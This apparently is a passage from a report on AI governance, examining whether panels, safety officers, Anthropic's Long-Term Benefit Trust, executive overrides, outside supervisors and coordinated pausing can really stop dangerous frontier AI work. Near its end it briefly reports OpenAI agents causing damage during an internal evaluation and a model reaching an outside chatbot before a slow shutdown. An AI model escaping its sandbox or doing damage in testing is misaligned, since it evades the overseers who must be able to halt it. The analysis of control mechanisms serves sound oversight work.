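Capture can weaken a check without any change to the rules. In the earlier example, each of nine panel members voted to stop a dangerous run with probability 0.7, and the panel, which needed five votes to stop a run, stopped 90% of dangerous runs. Suppose the members now depend on the company for their bonuses and next jobs, and give it the benefit of the doubt a little more often. If the probability falls to 0.6, the panel stops 73% of dangerous runs, and at 0.5 it stops only half. No member has to be corrupt, and nobody could detect the change from a single vote.

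A company's own safety officer will depend on it to some extent. In 2024 Anthropic made Kaplan, one of its founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder knows the company well and can command attention, but also has a great deal to lose from a long pause. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review must not have close personal relationships with its staff. But the policy's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, this would allow a reviewer that earns most of its income from them.

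Managers can also weaken a check without dismissing anyone. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. But according to Constantin, they agree that separate senior staff now lead the work on biological, cyber and other risks, and OpenAI says these leads all report to the head of safety. The new arrangement might work well, but if a team's main protection is that its leader cannot be fired, a reorganisation can still take away its staff or its overall view of the risks.

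Rosenbacke and colleagues test a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire them and who pays their pension. They cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions before both firms collapsed. NASA has a stricter standard for software that could endanger astronauts. The team that checks it has its own experts, managers and budget. A company that wants to protect its safety staff should therefore require the board's approval to dismiss them or to cut their budget, access or numbers.

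Such protection also makes a bad checker hard to remove. Fixed terms of perhaps three years would limit the damage, and a ban on working for the company for some time afterwards would reduce the temptation to please it. Neither measure would have protected OpenAI's directors in 2023. Nobody had the power to fire them, yet three of the four who voted to remove Altman left the board within days.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

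The Trust is the most developed attempt to give people who do not profit from an AI company power over it. Under the design Anthropic described in September 2023, the Trust would elect and remove a growing number of directors, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the chief executive cannot replace them. In 2025 they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board.

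The Trust has no direct power to stop a training run. If the chief executive refused to halt one, the trustees would have to put new directors on the board, the new directors would have to order a stop, and the staff would have to obey. OpenAI's board failed at the last step. The Trust has a veto over some risk reports but not over the safety policy. Anthropic requires the board only to consult it about changes to the policy.

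Anthropic's shareholders can take the Trust's powers away. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the Trust gains power over the board. The 2023 description did not give the percentages. Anthropic defended this arrangement as a failsafe for an experimental structure, which is reasonable, since the trustees could also make mistakes. But it means the Trust keeps its powers only until enough shareholders vote to remove them.

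Those details matter more now that the public can buy shares. Anthropic was preparing in August 2026 to list its shares, and they were trading by November. Suppose that changing the Trust takes 75% of the votes and that the holders of 70% of the votes take part. If the rule counts all votes, no change can pass, even if everyone taking part supports it. If it counts only votes cast, 52.5% of the total is enough. Because many small shareholders never vote, a listing could entrench the Trust under the first rule, or expose it under the second to investors who bought the shares for growth.

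The trustees are not known to have removed a director or forced a decision on management. They may never have needed to, and a chief executive may behave differently because they could. But that doesn't show their power would hold if they used it. OpenAI's board could have made the same argument until it fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and he was reinstated as chief executive within days.

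### Overrides that someone has to sign

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, advisers can recommend stronger safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the advice. Some power to override a panel is useful because panels make mistakes. How much harm it does depends on whether the person using it knows something the panel does not.

Suppose the nine-person panel reviews 1,000 runs, of which 100 are dangerous, and stops a run when at least five members vote to. It stops about 90 dangerous runs and 18 safe ones. If a chief executive with no better information than the panel reverses a third of these stops, 30 dangerous runs and 6 safe ones restart. The number of dangerous runs that go ahead rises from 10 to 40.

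Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish every override with a name and a reason, so the chief executive could still override the panel but could not do so quietly. Outsiders could also tell whether a company with no overrides had a panel it respected or one that never objected. If the reason would reveal a security flaw, the company could disclose the override at once and explain it after fixing the flaw.

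Requiring a signature for each override is not enough by itself, because signing can become routine, as it did with the six launch waivers NASA signed before Challenger's last flight. A company could limit this by automatically sending the third override in a year to the board.

Too much personal exposure can also distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to league tables that reward a surgeon for refusing the sickest patients. An executive who fears blame for every accident might stop safe work because it would be hard to defend. They propose that reviewers judge whether the executive disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing, rather than whether the outcome was good.

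### A stop that the company does not control

All the remedies so far leave the final decision with the company. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that an evaluator can only look and warn. As far as they could see, no laboratory had described an outsider who could stop anything.

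One proposal would place a supervisor inside each laboratory who could stop it from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so none would pay its own directly. A contract would set out what evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how the laboratory can appeal quickly.

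Banking offers a precedent for starting oversight without a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house when the country had no central bank. If rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it and, if it failed the examination, could suspend or expel it from a membership it needed. But outside overseers can leave their powers unused. Switzerland's regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many measures, but never the most drastic one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

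A contract is weakest when a stop is expensive, because the company could withdraw from it or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that cloud providers, insurers and investors make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud providers are probably the most important of these, because a company cannot train a frontier model without an enormous number of computers. In 2023 Microsoft's support enabled OpenAI's staff to defy the board, but a cloud provider could also enforce a stop by refusing to run the work.

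An order to pause also has to be carried out on the machines. OpenAI now runs its research jobs through a central system, called Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if researchers have not built a stop into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier models stops too. Stopping work can take much longer when it depends on people. When a model reached an outside chatbot in September, the monitoring software detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI does not appear to have given anyone outside the company control of this system.

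### A four-part test

Rosenbacke and colleagues set four requirements for a claim that somebody can say no. An identifiable person must own the decision. The arrangement must have a start date, past or future. There must be a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, the company must have used or tested the stop under independent observation, or there must be an honest statement that nobody has used or tested it.

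By December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly passed.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A person | "Leadership" decides, and the company has not named who made each decision in 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| A date | Given for its frameworks and most of its pauses | Given for each version of its policy |
| A number | Two formal requests for delay by the board's committee, known from court testimony | No known count of decisions that changed after a challenge |
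| A stop | Used several times, with no known independent observer | Used several times, with no known independent observer |

The test is easy to apply and hard to satisfy with general statements of support. Its weakness is that a company can use a stop that nobody resists. Altman and Amodei publicly defended their companies' main pauses in 2026, so those pauses are little evidence of how a stop would work if the chief executive opposed it. OpenAI's board used its power against a chief executive in 2023, which on paper would have met the last requirement, but the decision lasted less than a week. A better version would also check whether anyone important opposed the stop and whether it lasted.

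### If rivals carry on

The most general objection to these protections is that competition defeats them all. A company may have honest checkers, slow rules and an outside supervisor, and still achieve nothing by stopping if a careless rival builds the same model a few months later. Knowing this, its leaders will look for ways round the procedure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table shows invented payoffs for one of two companies, where higher numbers are better.

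| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company continues** | 4 | 1 |

The company gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the rival does. If both companies therefore continue, each gets 1, but each would get 3 if both paused.

Events in 2026 suggest that this objection is too pessimistic about short pauses. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold in August while Anthropic was saying its own most capable models did not need a pause. The objection is much stronger against a year-long pause.

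The payoffs may also be wrong. If a company's leaders think that a dangerous model could ruin them along with everyone else, continuing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and the main task would be to let them check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1987, when they agreed to allow inspections of each other's missile sites.

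### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a direct answer to the competition problem. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones. The other developers, once notified, would also pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use and hold back related research. Everyone would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

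The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among the companies, a shared auditor or a law. A shared auditor is an attractive first version. One organisation would test several companies' models and, under its contracts, notify all the companies when any of the models failed. This would prevent a developer from keeping a failure secret without requiring rivals to inspect one another.

If Alaga and Schuett's scheme had existed on August 7, 2026, OpenAI's warning about Astra might have obliged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to pause work on similar models. This is uncertain because Alaga and Schuett leave open how similar a model must be, and how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure. They want the threshold to be high, because one failure would interrupt the whole industry. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a round of testing, there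 is a 23% chance that at least one false alarm makes all five pause unnecessarily.

Making an agreement conditional, as the researchers did with their pledge to stop work, would remove much of the risk of going first. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. A company that signs and finds no partners is no worse off. But in the first table, each company would still gain 1 by secretly continuing after all had signed. To deter that, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1, so if an inspector catches half of all cheating, the penalty has to be above 2.

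Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. When rivals agree to limit what they develop or sell, a court may treat them as a cartel. Alaga and Schuett highlight this problem and think that notification through a third party could avoid some of it. A legal duty to pause would probably avoid more, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

Support for coordination has grown. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs collective action by the laboratories, along with government intervention, and OpenAI promised concrete proposals for pacing. Neither company has bound itself to stop when a rival's model fails a test.

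Even a signed agreement would depend on what happens inside each company. A shared auditor can warn the other companies only about models it has tested. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal evaluation, using a research model the company had no plans to release. For weeks, only OpenAI's own staff could have raised the alarm.
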